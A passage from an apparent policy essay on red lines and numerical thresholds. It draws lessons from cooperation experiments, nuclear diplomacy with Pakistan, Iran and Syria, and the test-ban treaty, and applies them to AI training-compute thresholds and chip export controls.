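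Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest began with a range of $0 to $240. After five rounds, a third of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, another third learned that it was between $108 and $132, and the others learned nothing new. To compare the groups on equal terms, Hurlstone and colleagues worked out how many would have been safe had the threshold been $120 in every case:

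- 90% of the groups that knew the threshold from the start,
- 30% of those that never learned more,
- 40% of those given the wider warning,
- 70% of those given the narrower one.

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on the share of safe groups is less certain, because with only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Even after the narrow warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132, or $22 a person, needed to make them completely safe.

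Uncertainty did less damage here than in the Magdeburg experiment, where a range of 100 to 200 almost completely destroyed cooperation. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none. So a government that knows only roughly where an AI capability becomes dangerous may still get some restraint by announcing that rough threshold. Better tests could increase that restraint, but in both experiments narrowing the range by 70% made hardly any more groups safe. The tests would have to locate the danger quite precisely while there was still time to act.

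### Noticing a gradual change

The players in these games read about the threshold on a screen. Outside the laboratory, a responder may have to notice a slow change for itself. Two studies of how people perceive the climate are relevant to how well it would notice such a change.

In a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Moore and colleagues analyzed more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States. They compared how much people in each county posted about the weather with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year. People commented on unusual temperatures at first but stopped when the same temperatures came back year after year. The researchers estimated that people judge what is normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. The mood of the posts did not improve, which suggests that people still disliked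 the weather but no longer found it strange. The study was observational, and people who stopped posting about the heat may still have noticed it.

A memory that short would be a serious problem for the responder that counts small steps. In the earlier model, a responder facing steps of 1 should act after about nine follow-up steps, when it is 90% sure that another will come. If it remembers only the last five steps, it never counts more than four follow-ups, so its estimate never rises above 83% and it never responds. People who compare each new AI system with last year's systems, and forget what systems could do when the limit was set, would be making this mistake.

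Liu and colleagues tested a possible remedy in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They showed people the same warming trend either as temperatures or as a yes-or-no record of whether a lake had frozen each winter. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be greater. The effect was moderate, with the average person who saw the lake record giving a higher rating than about two-thirds of those who saw temperatures. Further experiments with 398 people suggested that the lake record led people to see a sudden shift, although the change was gradual.

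The shift was an illusion, so a yes-or-no measure can draw attention to a change even when nothing has changed in kind. For AI, a measure of whether any system has done a certain job without human help might attract more notice than a test score that rises a few points at a time. But a developer could fairly reply that the newest system is hardly different from the last one. Liu and colleagues also asked people only for a judgment, and an alarmed responder may still decide that responding would require too great a sacrifice.

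### Four questions to ask of any limit

None of these studies tested a limit on AI. Barrett and Dannenberg's game comes closest to a working red line, and it worked partly because the experimenters supplied things that a limit on AI has to get in some other way. The €15 loss depended on a single chip. Every player could see what the group had given, and nobody could dispute the total because a computer had counted it. The computer then took the money automatically. A limit on AI may have some of these advantages and lack others, so it makes sense to ask about them separately:

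1. Does something change in kind there? The 150th chip removed the whole loss, but the last operation before a training run reaches 10^26 is just like all the others.
2. Can outsiders see the crossing when it happens? A developer can train and test a model inside its own data centre, and other people may find out months later or not at all.
3. Would observers with opposed interests agree that it happened? An extra dollar was enough to stop people agreeing on a letter of the alphabet, and a company with a product to sell has much more than a dollar riding on how people read a test result.
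4. Is a named party committed to a stated response? A government or a company has to decide to act, usually at some cost to itself, and if nobody in particular has promised to do it, each can wait for someone else.

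## Numerical limits in nuclear diplomacy that gave way or held

A government that wants to stop another country from building a nuclear weapon can draw the line at buying suspicious equipment, enriching uranium above a certain level, stockpiling more than a certain amount, assembling a bomb, or testing one. A test is easy to detect, but by then the country has a bomb. Enrichment happens much earlier, but countries also enrich uranium for power stations, so a government that objects to it has to set a numerical limit.

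Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argued that a red line is easiest to get around when it is arbitrary, with no natural break to mark it; when it is so imprecise that nobody is sure where it lies; when its crossing is hard to verify; or when it is incomplete, leaving open another route to the same end. He found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the territory states might have seized was in gray areas.

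### Why enrichment has no natural break

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel containing up to about 5% uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the percentage by removing other uranium atoms, almost all of them uranium-238.

Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To enrich the uranium to 5%, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms. Going from 5% to 20% means removing another 105, and going from 20% to 90% means removing only about 27 more.

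| Enrichment | Atoms remaining, including 7 of uranium-235 | Share of the work needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 191 | 59% |
| 4.5% | 156 | 65% |
| 5% | 140 | 67% |
| 20% | 35 | 89% |
| 60% | 12 | 97% |
| 90% | 8 | 100% |

The atom counts ignore losses. The last column uses separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and assumes that the plant's waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Other assumptions would change the shares somewhat, but most of the work would still come early. A country that stops at 5% has already done two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a weapon, even though it looks far from having one.

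Uranium does not suddenly become dangerous, physically, at any of these levels. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, calls uranium "highly enriched" from 20% by convention. The 5% limit has a practical justification, since a country that only wants ordinary reactor fuel has little need to exceed it.

### Pakistan and the 5% limit

The United States suspended aid to Pakistan in 1979 after discovering its enrichment plant at Kahuta. Soviet troops then invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan to pass aid to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to grant a five-year waiver of the law under which aid had been suspended, as the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) recounts.

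In December 1982 President Ronald Reagan told Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that American aid would end if Pakistan assembled or tested a nuclear device, transferred the technology, violated international safeguards, or extracted plutonium from spent fuel outside those safeguards. These conditions did not cover enrichment. In the summer of 1984 Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5%, and the United States tried to turn his assurance into a red line.

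American officials disagreed about what to threaten. Drafts in the declassified papers collected by Burr (2015) in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* ranged from a warning of the "gravest impact" to a plain statement that aid would end. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted the plain statement. He argued that softer language might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even while he stockpiled material for weapons.

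Reagan's letter of 12 September 1984 was less direct than Adelman had wanted. Reagan wrote that enrichment above 5% would have "the same significance" as the acts he had discussed with Zia in 1982, and the same implications for the two countries' security relationship, but he did not say that aid would end. Zia answered in November that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device, and did not mention the 5% limit. That same month, White House staff recorded the limit as 3%. In March 1985 the administration told Congress that it planned to supply Pakistan with 500 air defense missiles.

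In June 1986, Adelman reported in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* that Zia had broken his pledge. Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or more bombs, and the United States had done no more than "jawbone". Adelman assumed the government would not want to end aid, so he suggested halting military sales while it reviewed the matter. This smaller response is close to Schelling's advice to divide a threat into parts that a responder would be willing to carry out. Adelman admitted that if Zia refused to give way, Washington might have to back down and lose credibility.

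The administration continued to provide aid. In August 1987 Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that American intelligence showed enrichment above 90% at Kahuta. According to the National Security Archive, Zia laughed this off and said the Americans would have to accept his word.

By then Congress had created a second red line. From 1985 it allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Adelman's agency saw no convincing basis for certifying this, because the government defined possession to include having all the parts for quick assembly. Reagan certified it anyway. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* explains that some officials feared certification would become impossible if Pakistan told them the truth. Both governments therefore had an interest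 in agreeing that Pakistan had not crossed the line.

Congress let the waiver expire in 1987, which interrupted aid for six weeks, according to MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988). The yearly certifications continued until October 1990, when President George H. W. Bush concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before, so the United States had much less to lose by cutting off aid.

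The number was probably not the main problem in Pakistan's case, although the case is often taken as a lesson about numbers. The declassified papers do not show Pakistan creeping past 5% in small steps while Washington wondered which step mattered. American officials knew the limit, had evidence that Pakistan was far above it, and had a more urgent use for Pakistan. A ban on all enrichment might have done no better, since the law that Congress waived in 1981 already applied to enrichment programs intended for nuclear weapons, whatever the percentage.

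The limit on testing lasted longer. Pakistan held its first announced nuclear tests in May 1998, about two weeks after a series of Indian tests. No American president could have certified that a country had no bomb after it had exploded one, so a test would have forced a response. But Pakistan also had other reasons to wait, including the risk of provoking India.

### Iran from 3.67% to 60%

In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough uranium enriched to 20% to make one weapon after further enrichment. Iran kept producing this uranium but converted some into a form meant for reactor fuel, which kept the remaining stock below the amount analysts thought he meant. It also installed more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which shortened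 the time it would need to make a bomb. Netanyahu's line had the weakness Altman calls incompleteness. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) objected that early policy on Iran had focused too much on setting a red line.

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six major powers limited more of the steps toward a bomb. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium, measured in the gas form that centrifuges use. It also accepted limits on its centrifuges. IAEA inspectors measured what Iran produced, and the other parties could bring back United Nations sanctions if it broke the agreement. Twice in 2016, Iran slightly exceeded a separate limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and sent the surplus abroad.

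In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement and began restoring American sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran waited more than a year before exceeding the enrichment limit.

| Date | What Iran did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Enriched to about 4.5% | The United States added sanctions. Britain, France and Germany began the agreement's dispute procedure in January 2020 |
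| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | European governments protested. The new Biden administration joined indirect talks in April |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% | The talks continued, but the parties never restored the agreement |
| Early 2023 | Had particles of 83.7% uranium at one plant, which it called accidental | Inspectors investigated, but no government attacked |
| June 2025 | Held about 440 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites |

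Iran used salami tactics openly, announcing its main steps, describing them as a reply to American sanctions, and saying it would reverse them if it got relief. Washington had already imposed many of its strongest sanctions, so it had few new punishments to threaten short of force. Some of the steps also followed attacks on the program. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20% after gunmen killed a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, and Iran moved to 60% days after an explosion at the Natanz plant.

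No American president had said clearly how the United States would respond if Iran enriched uranium to 20% or 60%, so most of the levels Iran passed were thresholds rather than red lines. In December 2021, *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021) estimated that Iran needed perhaps a month to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Brewer and Miller wrote that every president since George W. Bush had kept "all options on the table" but, for most of that time, had not needed to say what would trigger an attack because Iran was too far from a bomb. They urged the Biden administration to decide which advances it would use force to prevent. Nearly three years later, *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024) was still calling on American policymakers to identify, declare and enforce a red line.

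On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the IAEA's rough measure, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% would have been enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel cited the growing stockpile and what it said was work on a weapon as reasons for its attack. Iran had already been enriching to 60% for four years, so the attack was not triggered by a new enrichment level. Britain, France and Germany then had United Nations sanctions restored that September.

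On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a larger scale. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, published that July, Levite and Dalton (2026) still wrote that countries' ability to approach a weapon without building one was a growing challenge.

Small steps allowed Iran to complete nearly all the enrichment work for a weapon before Israel and the United States attacked. The simple model of a responder who keeps count predicts roughly this outcome, although both countries also had reasons unrelated to the count. If the purpose of a limit is to prevent danger, a war after four years of enrichment to 60% is a much worse outcome than a response at 5% that Iran could have foreseen.

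### "A whole bunch" of chemical weapons

A leader's wording can also make a difference in kind less clear. When a reporter asked about Syria's chemical weapons in August 2012, President Barack Obama said that his red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculations.

Obama's warning to Syria about "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons left room for smaller amounts. "No use of chemical weapons" would have been a natural limit, like "no gas" in the Second World War. Vague wording had caused similar trouble with Israel, which promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested to American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count as introduced.

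Reports of small chemical attacks in Syria began within months. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. Obama said he needed more evidence. In June the White House said it was confident and estimated that 100 to 150 people had died in the attacks it knew about. It promised the opposition more help, including military support.

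On 21 August rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead, although other governments gave much lower figures. Obama prepared air strikes but asked Congress to approve them first, and approval looked doubtful. In September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria surrendered about 1,300 tons of chemicals but did not give up everything. After a sarin attack in April 2017, Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles.

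The sequence resembles salami tactics, with small attacks drawing weak responses before a large one. But it does not show that Syrian commanders were testing Obama's words, because they may have used gas in each place for local military reasons. More exact wording would not have solved the problem of proof. A small attack leaves few samples, and the Syrian government and its opponents blamed each other. The number of victims at Ghouta made the use of sarin much harder to dispute, but did not show who had used it.

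### How the 150-kiloton limit lasted

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limits underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A test of 160 kilotons is hardly different from one of 150. Neither country had ratified the treaty when the limit took effect in March 1976, but both said they would observe it.

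Designers cannot predict the force of a new weapon exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. A second treaty, signed in 1976, applied the same limit to individual nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. This prevented either country from presenting a larger weapons test as a construction project.

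Measurement was a harder problem. From abroad, the main evidence of a test's force was the earthquake it caused. Seismologists used a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

In this formula, a depends on the test site. The main American site, in Nevada, lies above hot rock that weakens seismic waves, while the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies above older, colder rock that carries them well. An explosion of the same yield therefore registered about 0.35 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36%. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula in Kazakhstan without a correction would have estimated a legal 150-kiloton test at about 440 kilotons.

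American experts knew that they needed a correction but disagreed about its size. Geological data and the yields of past tests would have helped, but the treaty required the two countries to exchange them only after ratification. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation". Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the measurements were consistent with Soviet compliance.

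That August the United States let Soviet scientists measure a nuclear test directly in Nevada, and in September the Soviet Union let American scientists do the same in Kazakhstan. One method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and scientists estimated the yield from how fast it shortened, without relying on distant seismic stations. The experiment also gave them explosions of known size for checking the seismic formulas.

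In 1990 the two countries signed a new protocol that allowed each to measure the other's larger tests in this way, and the treaty came into force that December. By then the Soviet Union had already held its last test, so there was little chance to see how well the new rules worked. They ended the dispute over how to measure tests, but they can't be the reason both countries appear to have stayed near or below the limit for the previous fourteen years.

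Part of the explanation may be that the limit was not very burdensome. The United States had rushed through several large tests before it took effect, and designers could test a bigger weapon at reduced power. Each side could also expect that if it resumed large tests, the other would too. The treaty did not specify this response, but it was easy to foresee and carry out.

### The same number with and without a bargain

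Schelling expected that negotiated lines could be more detailed than tacit ones, and the limits of 150 kilotons and 3.67% both fit that view. Iran is the more useful comparison because the number stayed the same while the conditions around it changed. While the 2015 agreement was working, Iran got sanctions relief for staying under 3.67%, inspectors measured its uranium by a method it had accepted, and a breach could bring the sanctions back. In 2018 the United States withdrew much of the relief while Iran was still complying. When Iran passed the limit the next year, inspectors could still measure enrichment, but Iran had much less to lose. Iran might have broken the agreement anyway, so the timing is strong evidence, but not proof, that losing the relief led to the breach.

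An arbitrary number can therefore hold if the parties have negotiated it, agree on how to measure it, and expect a response to a breach that the responder is willing to carry out. Agreed measurement will also matter for limits on AI. But it would not have saved the 5% limit in Pakistan, because Washington believed its own evidence and still chose not to act.

These few cases can't establish a success rate for numerical limits. Governments tend to announce red lines where they already expect trouble, and historians have more reason to study the ones that a rival crossed. Countries that never came near a limit leave little record of whether it influenced them. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, could make limits look more effective than they are, since the two governments may have agreed on 150 kilotons because neither badly wanted to go higher.

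## Limits on training compute and chips

The EU, the US federal government, California and New York have all used training compute to decide which AI models deserve extra scrutiny. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways developers can estimate it.

The hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the number of seconds they run, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed in use. Nvidia's H100, which many AI developers have used, can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in 23 days and 10^26 in just under eight months.

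The other method is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training, and then by six. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the model takes about four more. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

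Deciding which computation to count is harder. The Commission counts fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the computation used to make private synthetic data, even if the developer discards most of that data. It leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. It also accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may really have used slightly more than 10^25.

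### What the thresholds trigger

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What a developer above it must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
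| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report serious incidents, with more duties for the largest companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Much the same as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these rules forbids anyone to train a larger model. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and may argue that the presumption is wrong. The two weeks start when the developer learns that the model will pass the threshold, which may be before training begins.

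*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company can train above the 10^25 FLOP threshold without risking these penalties, provided it fulfils its duties. The nearest thing to a red line in the law is therefore the refusal to comply.

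*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban all training above a set level of compute. One sets the limit at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. All are round numbers, but the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

### Which numbers changed in 2026

The EU figure was still 10^25 in the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following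 months.

Training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A fixed compute threshold that once covered a handful of models soon covers many, and regulators come under pressure to raise it.

EU law requires the Commission to amend the training-compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The law defines the dangerous class as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission has said it does not read this as a fixed level of capability. A model could therefore leave the class because its rivals have improved, even though it can do as much harm as before.

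New York kept its training compute threshold but changed which developers it affects. The original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to JD Supra, it also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate the output of these larger ones, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment replaced this definition with one that follows California's. California's law has no explicit provision for distilled models. The heavier duties now fall on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

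The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also used the 10^26 threshold. It would have required a license to export the weights (the trained parameters) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### How capability moves beneath a fixed number

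Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train takes about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later (10^26 divided by 3²). If it improves sixfold a year, the same capability takes about 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
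|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the slower rate, a capability that once required training compute at the American threshold can be reached with compute at the European threshold a little over two years later. At the faster rate, this takes about 15 months.

Nobody knows very well how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months, which is a nearly threefold improvement in efficiency each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and other colleagues published in December 2025, used a wide range of tests and gave a higher figure, closer to sixfold. That same month Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which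 wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, suggested as a rough estimate that developers catching up with an existing capability might improve efficiency as much as sixtyfold a year. All of these figures are averages, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall much faster or slower.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, did better on most tests but took less than a sixth as many operations to train, far below the EU threshold.

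If regulators raise a threshold while efficiency is improving, the effects multiply. Suppose the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations three years after lawmakers set the original limit, with efficiency improving threefold a year. A model just under the new limit could be as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^27 operations at the start, 270 times the original limit.

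Distillation lowers the count further, because the Commission does not require a developer to include the compute used to train the larger "parent" model. A company could use 10^26 operations to train the parent and then a small fraction of that to train a model that does nearly as well on many tasks. The parent would still be subject to the law if the company sold it in Europe. If another company made the parent, or nobody released it, the smaller model may be the only one on the market. The Commission also leaves out the compute used to make publicly accessible synthetic data, since such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Read literally, this exclusion would let a developer lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

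Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how well it does, has changed how much capability developers get from each operation. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. OpenAI had apparently found that it gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger initial training run. The dip was probably temporary, since Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute again. But even within one company, a newer model doesn't always use more training compute than the one before it.

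Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each answer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes any duty based on this later computation. A user can increase it by any amount, with no natural stopping point, and the model's official training compute figure stays the same.

Almost all of this is drift, because a company that wants a cheaper model has a good reason to improve efficiency whether or not a law exists.

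### Dividing the work between companies

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider, and so responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the second company can add almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming the provider. That is nearly three times the amount at which a new model is presumed dangerous.

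The problem could be worse if several companies took turns training the same model. If five companies each added 30% of the original training compute, together they would add one and a half times the original amount, but none would have passed the one-third threshold. The Commission might well reject such an arrangement, because its guidelines aren't binding and it has promised to look at individual cases.

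The original developer can't use this method by itself. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that all the developer's later training counts as work on the same model, as does work that others do on its behalf. A modifier also gains nothing by claiming not to know how much compute the original used. According to the law firm Freshfields, the modifier's allowance is then a third of 10^25 if the original poses systemic risk. In the example, that is about a ninth of what the allowance would otherwise have been.

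California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California Assembly analysis. Two companies could have split 5 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning between them and each stayed below the threshold. SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which makes splitting the work less useful. But a cumulative count requires each company to know how much compute the previous ones used.

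### Chips built to fit under the limit

Since October 2022 the United States has also limited the performance of the chips that companies may sell to China. At first the Commerce Department required a license for chips that exceeded a limit on processing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced the connection speed of its A100 chip to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processing power unchanged, and sold it in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in much the same way. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

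A year later the department dropped the condition on connection speed and relied mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Most chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license, and some with a lower TPP also needed one if they packed their processing power into a small area. The H100's TPP was about 15,800.

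Nvidia responded with the H20, which it developed specifically for China, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Its TPP was only about 2,400, but it had fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The government allowed H20 sales again that summer.

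Nvidia knew the limit and designed its products to stay below it. This differs from salami tactics because Nvidia never crossed the line. With the A800, it exploited what Altman calls an incomplete red line. A better measure was a reasonable remedy, and the government adopted one in 2023.

### When the government moved the limit itself

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, it had been considered too capable for China under the earlier rules. Its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times that of the H20.

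Chips above the unchanged threshold of 4,800 still needed a license, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for chips up to the level of the H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the change. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an outside laboratory had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied when they passed through the United States.

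This was one large step, which the responder announced publicly. A better way of measuring chips would not have prevented it. Officials apparently worried that a strict ban was encouraging China to develop its own chips, and the tariff gave the government a financial interest in the sales.

Selling the H200 was also easier to defend because Nvidia had newer chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips. The government never agreed to let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips, which come between the two. But when Rubin has a successor, Blackwell will also be two generations behind, and Nvidia will be able to make the same argument for selling it. If a limit is set relative to the newest product, it rises with each new generation unless someone decides to stop it.

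China was less eager to buy H200s than Washington expected. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by May 2026, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

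### Renting what one may not buy

Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may also have been able to buy advanced Blackwell chips without a license for almost a year after Washington said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. One industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, according to Financial Express' *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips*. The Commerce Department issued guidance in mid-2026 to stop this, but it did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had.

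They could also rent computing power. The Commerce Department had advised that providing it was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

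By the Commission's hardware formula, 750 H100s running at half speed for a year would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit at one data centre could therefore still train a model around the EU threshold, though slowly.

A company could rent fewer chips in each of several places. The Commerce Department adds together data centres that share resources or workloads, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a company that spread one training run over ten sites would probably be caught. But running a finished model for customers requires much less communication between sites, and a company could do this from ten separate data centres with 700 chips each. The rule may change, since the department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets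 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Is compute worth measuring?

Most supporters of compute thresholds know that compute is a poor measure of danger, but they value it because developers have to plan large training runs in advance, so a regulator can learn about a run before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute limits for this reason, while acknowledging that better algorithms will make any fixed limit outdated. Large runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity.

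A high threshold also has the advantage of leaving most developers alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. A government with a small staff could examine those runs closely.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that data quality and techniques applied after training can matter as much as scale. Governments that set a fixed threshold were in effect claiming to know the scale at which new dangers would appear, which she thought nobody could predict well.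 If governments used compute thresholds at all, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds over time and combine them with other measures of risk.

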